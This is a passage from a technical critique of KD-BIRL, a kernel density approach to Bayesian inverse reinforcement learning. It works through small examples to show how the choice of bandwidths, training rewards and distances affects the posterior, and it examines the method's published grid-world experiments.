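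A mixture of demonstrators differs from a single demonstrator with intermediate preferences. If half the weight is on a demonstrator who always heads for A and half on one who always heads for B, the estimate describes a population split evenly between the two behaviors, rather than one individual who is indifferent between A and B. This is why the convergence proof by Mandyam and colleagues requires training rewards that sufficiently cover the space of possible rewards. Adding more demonstrations for the same few rewards makes each p̂_k more accurate but doesn't reduce the error from mixing them.

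The formula also weights each training task in proportion to its number of demonstrations. Mandyam and colleagues generate equal numbers, so this has no effect in their simulations. In data from real tasks, the numbers could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a reward halfway between two training rewards would then get 91% of its weight from the larger task. Setting all the m_k in the weights to the same value removes this imbalance, but the estimated densities for the smaller tasks will still be noisier.

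### Computing the state-action kernels once

The algorithm published by Mandyam and colleagues calculates the likelihood from all the training and test demonstrations each time it samples a reward. With 50 test pairs and 1,000 training pairs, that means evaluating 50,000 state-action kernels per sampled reward. But p̂_k(s,a) doesn't depend on the reward R, so we can compute it for every test pair and every training task before sampling starts.

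If the 1,000 training pairs come from ten rewards, they produce a table with 50 rows and ten columns. The sampler needs only this table and the ten training rewards. For each proposal, it calculates ten distances between rewards, turns them into weights, and takes a weighted average of each row. On the 144-state grid, the distances take roughly 1,440 multiplications and the averages take 500. The total is about 2,000 operations, compared with 15 million for a forward solve. Adding training demonstrations makes the table slower to build but doesn't slow the sampler, as long as the number of training rewards stays the same.

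Identical test pairs can share a row. The two-state world has only four possible pairs, so four rows are enough for any number of demonstrations.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also needs the gradient of the log-likelihood. With Euclidean distance and the kernel exp(−D²/(2h′)), differentiating the weighted average gives, for one observed pair,

∇ log p̂(s,a|R) = (R̄_(s,a) − R̄) / h′.

Here R̄ is the average of the training rewards weighted by w_k(R), and R̄_(s,a) is their average with weights proportional to w_k(R) p̂_k(s,a). Each observation therefore pulls R towards the training rewards that made it probable. The gradient is smooth, unlike the gradient of Q*, and we get it from the same table with little extra computation.

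### Why the sums should use logarithms

A computer using standard double precision stores any positive number below about 10^−324 as zero. If each of 1,000 test pairs has an estimated density of 0.4, their product is about 10^−398. The computed likelihood would be zero for this reward, and probably for every other reward. Adding the logarithms of the densities instead of multiplying them avoids this.

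The weights can fail in the same way. Suppose h′ = 0.01 and the squared distances from R to two training rewards are 16 and 17. The reward kernels are e^−800 and e^−850, which the computer stores as zero, so dividing by their sum gives 0/0. To avoid this, we work with the logarithms throughout:

ℓ_k = log m_k − d_r(R,R_k)² / (2h′)

log w_k(R) = ℓ_k − LSE(ℓ_1, …, ℓ_N)

log p̂(s,a|R) = LSE over k of [log w_k(R) + log p̂_k(s,a)]

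LSE stands for log-sum-exp, as in the soft Bellman equation. We calculate it by first subtracting the largest value M:

LSE(x_1, …, x_N) = M + log Σ_k exp(x_k − M)

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum can't become zero. With equal numbers of demonstrations, the two weights in the example are almost exactly 1 and 2 × 10^−22.

Taking logarithms doesn't help when a density is exactly zero. If h is close to zero and a test pair doesn't occur in any training task, its row of the table contains only zeros and every reward has zero likelihood. Using a larger h, or adding a small number to the count of every possible pair, prevents this.

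### The two-state example

In the two-state world, we use two training rewards (r_A, r_B), with (0,1) for a demonstrator who prefers B and (1,0) for one who prefers A. Both demonstrators follow the Boltzmann model with α = 1. We observe them at random moments long after they started, often enough that sampling error is negligible. With h close to zero, a state-action kernel counts only exact matches, so p̂_k(s,a) is the long-run frequency of the pair (s,a).

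| State and action | Training reward (0,1) | Training reward (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.084 | 0.505 |
| A, move | 0.2055 | 0.2055 |
| B, stay | 0.505 | 0.084 |
| B, move | 0.2055 | 0.2055 |

For the reward kernel, we use exp(−D²/(2h′)) with h′ = 0.5, which is exp(−D²). Suppose we want the likelihood of (B,stay) under the reward (0,0.5). Its squared distance is 0.25 from (0,1) and 1.25 from (1,0), so the kernels are 0.779 and 0.287. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the estimate is

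p̂(B,stay|R) = 0.731 × 0.505 + 0.269 × 0.084 = 0.392.

The exact value is the square of sigmoid(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.373, because the demonstrator must reach B and then choose to stay there. The same calculation for other rewards gives the following results.

| Reward | Weight on (0,1) | Kernel estimate of (B,stay) | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.500 | 0.294 | 0.250 |
| (0,0.5) | 0.731 | 0.392 | 0.373 |
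| (0,1) | 0.881 | 0.455 | 0.505 |
| (0,2) | 0.982 | 0.498 | 0.736 |

The estimate is wrong at (0,1), even though (0,1) is a training reward, because the other training task has 12% of the weight. The estimate is much too low at (0,2) because an average can't exceed the largest value it combines. With the preprint's kernel, exp(−D²/h′²), the weight on (0,1) at the reward (0,0.5) would be 0.982, and the estimate there would be 0.498 instead of 0.392.

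The squared distances to the two training rewards differ by 2d, where d = r_B − r_A as before, so the weight on (0,1) is sigmoid(d/h′). In this example, then, the kernel estimate depends only on d, as the exact likelihood does. This follows from the symmetric placement of the training rewards and does not hold in general. With training rewards (0,1) and (0,−1), for example, the weights would depend on r_B alone, and adding a constant to both rewards would change the estimated likelihood.

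Suppose we take ten snapshots of a new demonstrator: five of (B,stay), two of (B,move), two of (A,move) and one of (A,stay). To compute the posterior, we use a prior that makes every value of r_A and r_B between 0 and 1 equally likely, as Mandyam and colleagues do in their smaller grid worlds. Under the kernel posterior, B has a probability of 0.83 of being the better state, and the mean of d is 0.32. The exact figures are 0.88 and 0.37. This is a good approximation for a method that uses only two training rewards and no Q-values.

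The kernel version gets no information from the four snapshots in which the demonstrator moves. Both training demonstrators move equally often, so the estimate for these pairs is 0.2055 for every R. Under the exact model, moving is most common when d = 0 and becomes rarer as either state becomes more attractive, so these snapshots are evidence that d is small. Adding a third training reward of (0,0) would let the kernel version use this evidence.

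If the data are an unbroken trajectory instead of snapshots, we divide each estimate by the total for its state. At (0,0.5), the estimated probability of staying in B is 0.392/(0.392 + 0.2055) = 0.656, compared with an exact value of 0.611.

The result would be different if the training demonstrators were optimal, as they are in the simulations by Mandyam and colleagues. In the long run, the demonstrator with reward (0,1) would always stay in B and the one with reward (1,0) in A. The estimate for (B,stay) would then equal the weight itself, sigmoid(d/h′). This has the same form as the Boltzmann probability of heading for B, sigmoid(0.9 α d), with 1/h′ in place of 0.9α. All the randomness in the predicted behaviour would come from the bandwidth, and h′ = 0.5 would correspond to an α of about 2.2. An observer who chose KD-BIRL to avoid specifying α would therefore still specify it by choosing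 h′.

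## Choosing training rewards, distances and bandwidths, and how each choice goes wrong

A KD-BIRL user chooses the training rewards, two distances and two bandwidths instead of writing down a formula for the demonstrator's choices. A bad choice rarely causes an obvious failure. The weights in the estimate always add up to one, so the sampler always returns a posterior, which can look reasonable even when the demonstrations have hardly affected it.

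The two-state examples below use the training rewards (0,1) and (1,0), Boltzmann demonstrators with α = 1, and the reward kernel exp(−D²/(2h′)). The bandwidth h′ is 0.5 except where we vary it.

### Rewards unlike any training reward

The estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks' densities, so for any state-action pair it lies between the lowest and highest of those densities. In the two-state world, the estimated probability of (B,stay) can't exceed 0.505. A demonstrator with d = 5 stays in B 98% of the time, which no choice of weights can reproduce. The estimates at d = 3 and d = 10 differ by less than 0.3%, so the posterior spreads over whatever large values of d the prior allows.

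Far from the training rewards, the estimate reproduces the behaviour from the nearest training task. At the reward (0,5), for example, the weight on (0,1) is 0.99995, so the estimate predicts the behaviour of a demonstrator with d = 1. The estimate is just as definite there as at a training reward.

The denominator of the formula, which is the sum of the reward kernels, is tiny when a reward is far from all the training rewards. It is 1.14 at (0,1) but 0.0000001 at (0,5), and dividing by it hides the difference. The sum is therefore worth recording for each posterior sample. If it is tiny for most of them, the user can add training rewards where those samples lie, or restrict the prior to the region that the training rewards cover and report the restriction.

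### N training rewards inform at most N − 1 directions

With a Gaussian kernel and Euclidean distance, we can work out exactly which aspects of the reward the demonstrations can inform. The log ratio of the weights on training rewards R_k and R_l is

log[w_k(R)/w_l(R)] = log(m_k/m_l) + [‖R − R_l‖² − ‖R − R_k‖²] / (2h′).

When we expand the two squared distances, ‖R‖² appears in both and cancels. This leaves

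log[w_k(R)/w_l(R)] = constant + R · (R_k − R_l) / h′,

where the constant doesn't depend on R. The candidate reward therefore affects the weights only through its dot products with the differences between training rewards. With N training rewards, the N − 1 differences R_2 − R_1, …, R_N − R_1 determine all the others. If R moves at right angles to all of them, the likelihood stays the same. In those directions only the prior matters, however many demonstrations we collect.

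Suppose we use ten training rewards on the 144-state grid, each equal to 1 in a different cell and 0 elsewhere. The other 134 cells have the same reward in every training task, so the likelihood doesn't depend on their rewards. If the test demonstrator heads for one of those cells, we would instead infer that it was pursuing whichever training goals lead demonstrators to similar places. With an independent Gaussian prior of equal variance on each cell's reward, at least 135/144, or 94%, of the prior's total variance remains in the posterior.

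A user can detect this by comparing the posterior's spread with the prior's in each direction. Learning about all 144 directions takes at least 145 training rewards, or 144 if we ignore the constant that never affects behaviour. With a simulator, the 145 forward solves take about 2 × 10^9 operations, or two seconds at a billion operations per second. An observer who relies on existing data from ten tasks can't fix the problem by adding training rewards.

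The result also explains why the kernel estimate in the two-state example depended only on d. The two training rewards have the same sum, so adding a constant to both entries of R changes none of the dot products. The same holds in any world if we subtract from each training reward its average over states.

### What counts as a nearby reward

Without that adjustment, the Euclidean distance between two rewards can be a poor guide to how much the resulting behaviour differs. The rewards (0,1) and (1,2) produce identical behaviour, while (0,1) and (1,0) express opposite preferences, yet the rewards in each pair are √2 apart.

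Cosine distance ignores scale, so it treats (0,0.5), (0,1) and (0,2) as the same reward. This is correct for strictly optimal demonstrators, since doubling every reward doesn't change the best action. For Boltzmann demonstrators with a fixed α, it discards the information about scale contained in the frequency of mistakes. Cosine distance is also sensitive to added constants. The rewards (10,11) and (11,10) express opposite preferences, but their cosine is 0.995, so they count as almost identical. Subtracting each reward's average first turns the cosine into a correlation, which is −1 for this pair.

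The same difficulty arises in other methods that compare rewards. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a search for rewards that explain the demonstrations well. The search predicts how well a new reward will fit from the fit of similar rewards already tried. According to one of the paper's published reviews, standard Bayesian optimisation didn't work, and the search needed a specialised kernel. The most faithful distance would compare the behaviour that two rewards produce, but finding that behaviour requires a forward solve for each reward, which KD-BIRL is meant to avoid.

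*Density Estimation*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, recommends rescaling the coordinates to equal variance, because Euclidean distance treats them as if they were on the same scale. If one reward coefficient ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the distance between two rewards depends almost entirely on the first. Rescaling fixes this, but it also gives a coefficient that hardly affects behaviour as much influence on the distance as one that largely determines behaviour.

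### Why the number of dimensions has to be small

A kernel estimate needs samples near the point of interest, and nearby samples become rare as the number of dimensions grows. Chen (2025, *Lecture 6*) shows that even with the best bandwidth, the mean squared error in q dimensions shrinks only in proportion to m^(−4/(4+q)), where m is the number of samples. If we ignore constants, a mean squared error of 0.01 requires m = 10^((4+q)/2).

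| Dimensions, q | Example | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single number | about 300 |
| 6 | Three features and three reward coefficients | 10^5 |
| 28 | Two coordinates, one action and the 25 rewards of a 5 × 5 grid | 10^16 |

The target isn't demanding, since a mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of about 0.1. The omitted constants could change these figures a lot, but not their growth with dimension. *The curse of dimensionality* uses a different baseline, the accuracy of 100 samples in one dimension, and matching it takes 10,000 samples in six dimensions and 63,096 in eight.

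In a finite world, we can count exact matches of state and action instead of smoothing, so only the rewards add dimensions. For the 5 × 5 grid, the rewards still have 25 dimensions, so we need about 3 × 10^14 samples, each from a demonstrator with a different reward.

A better estimator wouldn't remove the problem because, according to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, no method can beat this rate for every density of the same smoothness. The notes call precise estimation in high dimensions "hopeless" and suggest settling for an approximation that finds the regions where most of the probability lies. That might be enough for finding clusters in data, but a posterior depends on the ratio of the densities under two rewards, and this ratio has to be accurate for every pair the test demonstrator produces.

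Faster convergence rates are possible when most components don't matter. Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021), in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, obtain a rate that depends on the number of relevant components instead of the total. This could help if the rewards of only two or three cells affected behaviour, but not when a demonstrator weighs all 25 cells against each other, because all 25 are then relevant.

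Uniformly drawn training rewards also tend to miss the rewards that people test most often. A reward of 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere is a corner of the cube in which every cell's reward lies between 0 and 1. In 25 dimensions, a random point in the cube is typically about 2.9 from any given corner, and few points are much closer. Only 0.4% of the cube's volume (0.8^25) is more than 0.1 from every face, so nearly every training reward is close to the boundary, where kernel estimates are less accurate. According to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, the error from smoothing near a boundary is proportional to the bandwidth instead of its square.

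### What features leave out

Describing the reward by a few features is the practical way to keep the number of dimensions low, but it rules out any reward the features can't express. On a 10 × 10 grid with the cell's two coordinates as features, the reward is θ_1 x + θ_2 y, which is highest at a corner, or along a whole edge if one coefficient is zero. None of these rewards fits a demonstrator who heads for the middle of the grid.

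The mismatch doesn't show in the posterior. The training demonstrators spend most of their time near corners, so the estimated density of the middle cells is low under every reward, and dividing by p(D) removes this common factor. The remaining differences between rewards depend on the tails of the kernels and on which training demonstrators happened to pass through the middle.

Features can also omit the action. If d_s compares features that contain only coordinates, two state-action pairs with the same cell but different actions are at distance zero. The estimate then reflects where a demonstrator spends its time, but not which actions it takes there.

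For a simulated sepsis task, Mandyam and colleagues learn the features with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The network reduces 46 measurements of a patient and one action to three features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favors keeping whatever varies most across patients. The features could therefore omit a measurement that rarely changes but matters greatly to a doctor. Before using such features, we could check whether they predict the demonstrators' actions nearly as well as the full measurements do.

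### Bandwidths that are too wide or too narrow

If h′ is very wide, all the training tasks get the same weight at every reward. The likelihood is then nearly constant, so the posterior is close to the prior. If h′ is very narrow, each reward's likelihood comes from the nearest training reward. The likelihood is then constant within the region around each training reward and jumps at the boundaries between regions, so inference amounts to choosing among N candidates.

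The ten snapshots from the previous section (five of staying in B, one of staying in A and four moves) show both effects under the same uniform prior on r_A and r_B between 0 and 1.

| Reward bandwidth h′ | Probability that B is better | Mean of d |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.88 | 0.37 |

With h′ = 5, the posterior is barely different from the prior, which gives 0.50 and 0. With h′ = 0.05, the posterior puts too much probability on B being better. The mean of d looks about right, but only because the prior limits d to at most 1. The likelihood is almost the same at d = 0.2 and d = 0.9.

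A poor choice of the state-action bandwidth h causes similar problems. If we write the two states and two actions as one-hot vectors and set h = 1 in the kernel exp(−D²/(2h)), each observation of staying in B also counts partly as moving from B and as staying in A. A single observation of (B,stay) should favour the reward (0,1) over (1,0) by 6 to 1, but the smoothed densities of the two training tasks favour it by only 1.7 to 1.

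When h is close to zero, a pair that never occurred in a training task gets an estimated probability close to zero for that task. For example, the pair (A,stay) has a probability of 0.084 under the reward (0,1), so there is a 17% chance that it never appears in 20 independent snapshots from that task. If it doesn't appear, a single (A,stay) in the test demonstrations would count heavily against every reward near (0,1).

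Mandyam and colleagues use a rule of thumb by default. The best-known one is Silverman's, which Chen's lecture notes give as

width = 0.9 × min(σ, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5),

where σ is the standard deviation of the data and IQR is the range of their middle half. Silverman proposed it because an earlier version, 1.05 × σ × n^(−1/5), often smoothed separate peaks into one. Both versions come from the best bandwidth for a single variable with a bell-shaped density. Training rewards from a few tasks don't look like that.

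We also have to decide whether n counts training rewards or pairs. Suppose ten training rewards have entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that σ is 0.29. The rule gives a width of 0.16 if n is the number of rewards, and 0.065 if n is the number of pairs and there are 1,000 of them. If n counts pairs, collecting more demonstrations for the same ten rewards narrows the kernel further, even though the rewards are no closer together.

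In four dimensions, the nearest of ten random training rewards is about 0.4 away from a typical candidate. With a width of 0.065, a training reward at distance 0.40 gets over 99% of the weight when the only other one is at 0.45. The number of different rewards is therefore the more sensible n. In exp(−D²/(2h′)), h′ is a variance, so it equals the square of the width this rule gives.

Cross-validation chooses the bandwidth by testing how well the estimate predicts data left out of the fit. *Fast Nonparametric Conditional Density Estimation* scores each bandwidth by the likelihood of these held-out points. Its probabilistic approximation made the calculation between 50 and 3.8 million times faster, and its deterministic one between 1.25 and 667 times faster. But according to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, cross-validation for a density chooses a bandwidth of zero when the data set contains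 repeated values.

In KD-BIRL, every pair in a training task has the same reward. If we leave out one pair, the best predictors are usually the other pairs from the same task, because their reward distance is zero. The score then favours a very small h′, which is useless for a reward between the training rewards. A better test leaves out a whole training task and predicts its demonstrations from the other tasks, as the method must do for the test task. This test needs no extra forward solves.

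Bandwidth selection has no standard solution. *Consistency, efficiency and robustness of conditional disparity methods* (2013) describes it as "not particularly well studied" for conditional densities and uses a simple form of cross-validation. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026), which applies kernel estimates to systems with unknown dynamics, still chooses from rules of thumb, cross-validation and plug-in methods. A plug-in method estimates how sharply the density curves and uses that estimate in the formula for the best bandwidth.

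Even the bandwidth that estimates the density most accurately can give a misleading posterior. According to Chen's notes, the systematic error at this bandwidth is about as large as the random error, so confidence intervals that account only for random error miss the true density too often. KD-BIRL accounts for neither error, because it computes the posterior as if the density estimate were exact.

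### When the joint density hides the evidence

KD-BIRL estimates how often a state and an action occur together. In the two-state example, (A,move) is equally common under both training rewards, so observing it gives no evidence for one reward over the other. A demonstrator who prefers B is more likely to move when in A but is in A less often, and the two effects cancel exactly.

If we know that the demonstrator started in A, its move to B is good evidence about the reward. The move has a probability of 0.711 under the reward (0,1) and 0.289 under (1,0), which favours (0,1) by 2.46 to 1. If we place a demonstrator in A ten times and it moves to B every time, the conditional probabilities favour (0,1) by about 8,100 to 1, but the joint density still gives even odds.

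Dividing the estimated density by the state's total, as described earlier, doesn't fully solve this. At the reward (0,0.5), the estimated probability of moving out of A is 0.511, but the exact value is 0.611. The demonstrator that prefers A spends more time there, so its behaviour has too much influence on the estimate for that state.

A better method is to estimate p̂_k(a|s) separately for each training task and then average the estimates with the weights w_k(R). In the example, this gives 0.731 × 0.711 + 0.269 × 0.289 = 0.597. This method requires enough visits to s in each training task. An optimal demonstrator with reward (0,1) that starts in B never visits A, so we can't estimate what it would do there. When we generate the training data ourselves, we can avoid this problem by starting demonstrators in every state.

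### What the consistency theorem assumes

Mandyam and colleagues prove a lemma about the likelihood and a theorem about the posterior. According to the lemma, the kernel estimate converges to the true p(s,a|R) for every state-action pair and reward as the number of training pairs m grows and the bandwidths shrink slowly enough. It holds if p(s,a|R) is twice differentiable and the training rewards cover the whole reward space.

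The theorem also assumes that the number of test demonstrations, n, grows. Besides the condition on the prior mentioned earlier, it requires the space of rewards to be closed and bounded. The posterior then concentrates on rewards that produce nearly the same distribution of state-action pairs as the true reward, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

Strictly optimal demonstrators violate the smoothness assumption. In a simple example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent at position x receives a reward of c·x. It should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so its behaviour changes abruptly at c = 0 and nowhere else. In the two-state world, this change happens at d = 0. Yet Mandyam and colleagues generate their simulated demonstrations from optimal policies.

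The lemma's conclusion still mostly holds, because kernel estimates converge wherever the density is continuous in the reward, and a continuous prior normally gives the jumps zero probability. With a finite bandwidth, however, the estimate blurs each jump. For example, with optimal training demonstrators and d = 0.5, the estimated long-run probability of (B,stay) is 0.73, although an optimal demonstrator with that reward would eventually stay in B forever.

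A Boltzmann demonstrator's likelihood is continuous in the reward, but it can have kinks where the optimal policy changes, because Q* has kinks there. The density is not twice differentiable at these points, so Chen's results imply a systematic error proportional to the kernel's width instead of its square. The estimate still converges, but more slowly.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that a soft-optimal policy changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the reward, so a small change in reward cannot make the policy jump. A user could therefore generate smoother training data from soft-optimal demonstrators. This only makes sense if the test demonstrator is also soft-optimal.

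The coverage assumption is harder to meet, because more demonstrations for the same N training rewards don't remove the error from averaging over tasks. The two-state estimates were wrong even with exact long-run frequencies, which amount to infinitely many demonstrations per task.

For the reward part of the estimate, the effective number of samples is therefore N, not m. One pair from each of 1,000 training rewards covers the space far better than 100 pairs from each of ten. On the 144-state grid, 1,000 forward solves take about 15 seconds. If each solve means training a network for ten hours, they take over a year on one machine, while drawing more pairs from the same policies takes much less time. Users with limited computing time are then tempted to draw more pairs from the policies they already have, even though these help least with coverage.

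The proofs also treat the pairs as independent draws, but successive pairs in a trajectory overlap. For training data, this mainly means that a long trajectory contains less information than the same number of independent pairs would. For example, once an optimal demonstrator has reached B, another 1,000 steps there add nothing new.

In test data, the overlap causes the double counting described earlier. Over a long trajectory in the two-state world, the posterior can still concentrate in the right place because the long-run frequencies are correct, but its standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 1.4.

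### How small errors grow with more demonstrations

Suppose the estimated log-probability of each observation is too high by 0.01 for one reward and correct for another. Over 50 observations the errors add up to 0.5, which inflates the likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.6. Over 1,000 observations they add up to 10, and the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. An error that is the same for every reward would cancel in the ratio, but there is no reason to expect a kernel estimate to have the same error for every reward.

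We also can't count on the errors averaging out, because the kernel estimate contains one value for each pair and training task, and every repetition of a pair reuses the same value and its error. If each observation instead had its own independent error of about 0.01, the total over 1,000 observations would be only about 0.3.

*The frontier of simulation-based inference* (2019) describes density estimation as particularly well suited to problems with many independent observations, because the slow simulations don't have to be repeated for new data. This saves computation, but the more observations we have, the more precise the estimate needs to be.

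The true evidence also grows with the number of observations, so the posterior still settles on the reward whose estimated density best matches the data. Suppose the true d is 0.5, which makes the true probability of heading for B 0.611, and we average the two training tasks' action probabilities as above. The estimated probability reaches 0.611 at d = 0.58, so with a flat prior the posterior centres on about 0.58 in the long run.

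| Observed choices | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from centre to true d, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 2.6 |

The error of 0.08 is negligible compared with the ordinary uncertainty after 100 choices, but after 10,000 the posterior practically excludes the true value, and further demonstrations concentrate it more tightly around the wrong one. The proof of the consistency theorem avoids this problem by letting the kernel estimate converge to the true likelihood before increasing the number of test demonstrations.

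Noise in the training data also makes the estimates less accurate. Because (A,stay) is rare under the reward (0,1), estimating its log-probability to within about 0.01 takes roughly 110,000 independent training pairs. A less precise estimate is enough if the error shifts the posterior by less than the posterior's width. As a rough guide, the training tasks near the test reward should each have many more pairs than the test task.

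*Scalable simulation-based inference for implicitly defined models using a metamodel* (2023) fits a smooth curve to noisy simulated log-likelihoods, for cases where their random error isn't small compared with the statistical error. It notes that the average of the simulated log-likelihoods can curve differently from the true log-likelihood. The curvature at the peak determines the width of the posterior, so simulation noise can distort the stated uncertainty even when the peak is in the right place.

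## What the kernel method's experiments show

Mandyam and colleagues test KD-BIRL on small grid worlds and on a simulator of hospital patients with sepsis. They choose the true reward and generate both the training and the test demonstrations from optimal policies. The training demonstrators therefore behave just as the test demonstrator would if it had their rewards, which is the best case for the method.

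### Expected value difference

Their main score is the expected value difference, or EVD. It measures how much true reward an agent loses by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one:

EVD = |V(π_true; R_true) − V(π_inferred; R_true)|

Here V(π; R) is the discounted reward that policy π earns under reward R, averaged over starting states. The policy π_true is optimal for the true reward, and π_inferred is optimal for the inferred one. Reward differences that don't affect decisions, such as an added constant, don't change the score. It can also be used to compare methods that describe rewards differently.

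In the two-state world with true rewards (0,1), if the inferred reward has a positive d, the agent goes to B and the EVD is 0, whether d is 0.01 or 100. If d is negative, the agent goes to A and the EVD is 9 from either starting state. The average EVD of a posterior's samples is therefore 9 times the posterior probability that A is better. For the ten snapshots used earlier, this gives the following scores.

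| Posterior | Probability that B is better | Average EVD |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, h′ = 5 | 0.55 | 4.1 |
| Kernel, h′ = 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Kernel, h′ = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.88 | 1.1 |

The overconfident posterior with h′ = 0.05 scores better than the exact one because most of the probability is already on the right side, and putting even more there lowers the average EVD. If we plan with the posterior mean instead of individual samples, all four posteriors have an EVD of 0. A low EVD is good evidence that a method leads to good decisions in the same environment, but not that its stated uncertainty is right.

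To calculate the EVD of a sampled reward, Mandyam and colleagues train an optimal agent for that reward and estimate the agent's value from simulated demonstrations. The estimates contain random error, and because the EVD is the absolute difference between two values, errors in either direction count as a loss. If each value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, even a perfectly inferred reward has an average EVD of 1.13.

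The error bars in the preprint are 95% confidence intervals across the sampled rewards, and those in the journal version are standard errors. Both shrink as the sampler draws more rewards from the same posterior, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with new demonstrations.

### The 2 × 2 grid

The smallest grid has four cells and five actions: up, down, left, right and no action. The true reward is [0,0,0,1], so the demonstrator goes to the fourth cell and stays there. The prior on each cell's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. In the preprint, Mandyam and colleagues plot the posterior for each cell and report that the posteriors from KD-BIRL and the original Bayesian method are both more concentrated around the true reward than those from AVRIL.

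The demonstrations can't identify the true reward, so concentrating around it is an odd goal for the posterior. An optimal demonstrator with the reward [0.4,0.4,0.4,0.6] would also go to the fourth cell and stay there. With an exact likelihood for optimal behaviour, the posterior would be close to the prior restricted to rewards that are highest in the fourth cell. Its mean would be about 0.8 for that cell and 0.4 for each of the others. A posterior packed tightly around [0,0,0,1] is narrower than the demonstrations justify.

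The true reward also lies at a corner of the range that the prior allows, which hides one type of error. The original method and AVRIL both use α = 1, which assumes a demonstrator that sometimes makes mistakes. When the demonstrator never makes any, the Boltzmann model fits its behavior best when the gaps between rewards are as large as possible. The largest gap the prior allows is 1, which is also the true gap. If the true reward were [0.4,0.4,0.4,0.6], the same tendency would show up as an error.

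The journal version raises a more serious problem. It names two training rewards for this grid, [1,0,0,0] and [0,1,0,0]. As shown earlier, N training rewards can inform at most N − 1 directions, so two can inform only one. With the Gaussian kernel, Euclidean distance and equal numbers of demonstrations, the weights satisfy

log[w_1(R)/w_2(R)] = (r_1 − r_2)/h′.

The rewards of the third and fourth cells don't appear, so their posterior should equal the uniform prior, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, whatever the test demonstrator does. The rewards of the first two cells should also have wide distributions. Even if the demonstrations established exactly that r_1 = r_2, each could still take any value between 0 and 1.

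Yet Mandyam and colleagues report a posterior that concentrates around the true reward in all four cells. The formula can't produce that result from these two training rewards and a uniform prior. Even in the best case, with r_1 = r_2, the fourth cell would have the highest reward in only a third of the posterior samples. An agent planning with one of the other samples would usually head for the wrong cell.

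The paper's appendices list no other training rewards for this grid. Anyone reproducing the experiment can start from the public KD-BIRL repository on the lab's GitHub page, bee hive. The 2 × 2 result is weak evidence for the method until someone resolves the mismatch.

Adding [0,0,1,0] and [0,0,0,1] as training rewards would make the demonstrations informative about all the differences between cells. But one of the training rewards would then be the true reward, so the test would mostly show that KD-BIRL can recognise a demonstrator already in its training data.

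In a separate test on the 2 × 2 grid, Mandyam and colleagues vary both bandwidths and plot the posterior for the fourth cell. The posterior changes more with the reward bandwidth h′ than with the state-action bandwidth h, and they advise tuning both. They report drawing training rewards uniformly in simulated environments. If the training rewards were only [1,0,0,0] and [0,1,0,0], neither bandwidth could affect the posterior for the fourth cell.

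### Counting forward solves on a 4 × 4 grid

Mandyam and colleagues test the computational argument on a 4 × 4 grid with a reward of 1 in a single cell. They plot the expected value difference (EVD) of the sampled rewards against the number of forward solves, counting AVRIL as using one solve in total.

KD-BIRL reaches a lower EVD with fewer solves than the original method, whose samples still have high EVDs at the end of the plotted range. AVRIL's EVD levels off above KD-BIRL's. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that the original method does badly partly because the plot stops before its sampler converges, which they say takes several thousand steps.

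The comparison is useful if forward solves are so slow that we can run only a few. On this grid they are very fast. With 16 cells, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95, one solve by value iteration takes about 230,000 operations, so five thousand solves take about a second at a billion operations per second. The experiment illustrates how KD-BIRL would save time in a larger world, but doesn't demonstrate a worthwhile saving in this one. The journal version lists only 2 × 2, 5 × 5 and 10 × 10 grids, so this test is no longer part of the published evidence.

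### Twenty-five separate rewards

Mandyam and colleagues use the 5 × 5 grid to test the limits of the kernel estimate, because they expect that it can't learn 25 independent rewards accurately. The posterior mean is correctly highest in the upper right corner, but it is clearly wrong in some other cells. They conclude that the method struggles to learn this many independent rewards.

They also say that the posterior mean encourages the same behaviour as the true reward, citing the position of the highest cell, but that isn't enough to establish it. If an agent is k steps from the corner and the cells in between have zero reward, staying put forever is better than leaving when the current cell's reward is more than γ^(k−1) times the corner's. With a discount factor of 0.9 and k = 4, the threshold is 73%, so a cell that wrongly gets three quarters of the corner's reward would keep the agent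 there. Computing the EVD of the posterior mean would settle the question with one extra solve.

Some of the apparent errors may only reflect missing evidence. If the demonstrations contain no information about a cell's reward, its posterior mean stays at the prior mean of 0.5, which looks wrong if the true reward is 0. The posterior's spread would show whether the estimate is uncertain or confidently wrong, but the preprint's figure for this grid shows only the mean.

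The exact posterior would have been a better reference, and sampling from it was feasible. At the speed Bajgar and colleagues measured for PolicyWalk on a 36-state grid, a thousand effective samples take two and a half hours, and a 25-cell grid should take less. Comparing KD-BIRL with these samples cell by cell would separate the kernel estimate's error from the uncertainty in the exact posterior.

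### Two weights on a 10 × 10 grid

On the 10 × 10 grid, the only unknowns are the weights on the cell's two coordinates. Mandyam and colleagues test true weights of [1,1] and [−1,1] and report that KD-BIRL recovers the weights' signs and relative sizes in both cases.

The [−1,1] test is more convincing than the [1,1] test because its prior favours the correct weights less. That prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, which gives the correct pair of signs a probability of only 25%. The prior for [1,1] has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 for each weight, so it gives the correct signs a probability of 58%, and its mean already has the right ratio between the weights.

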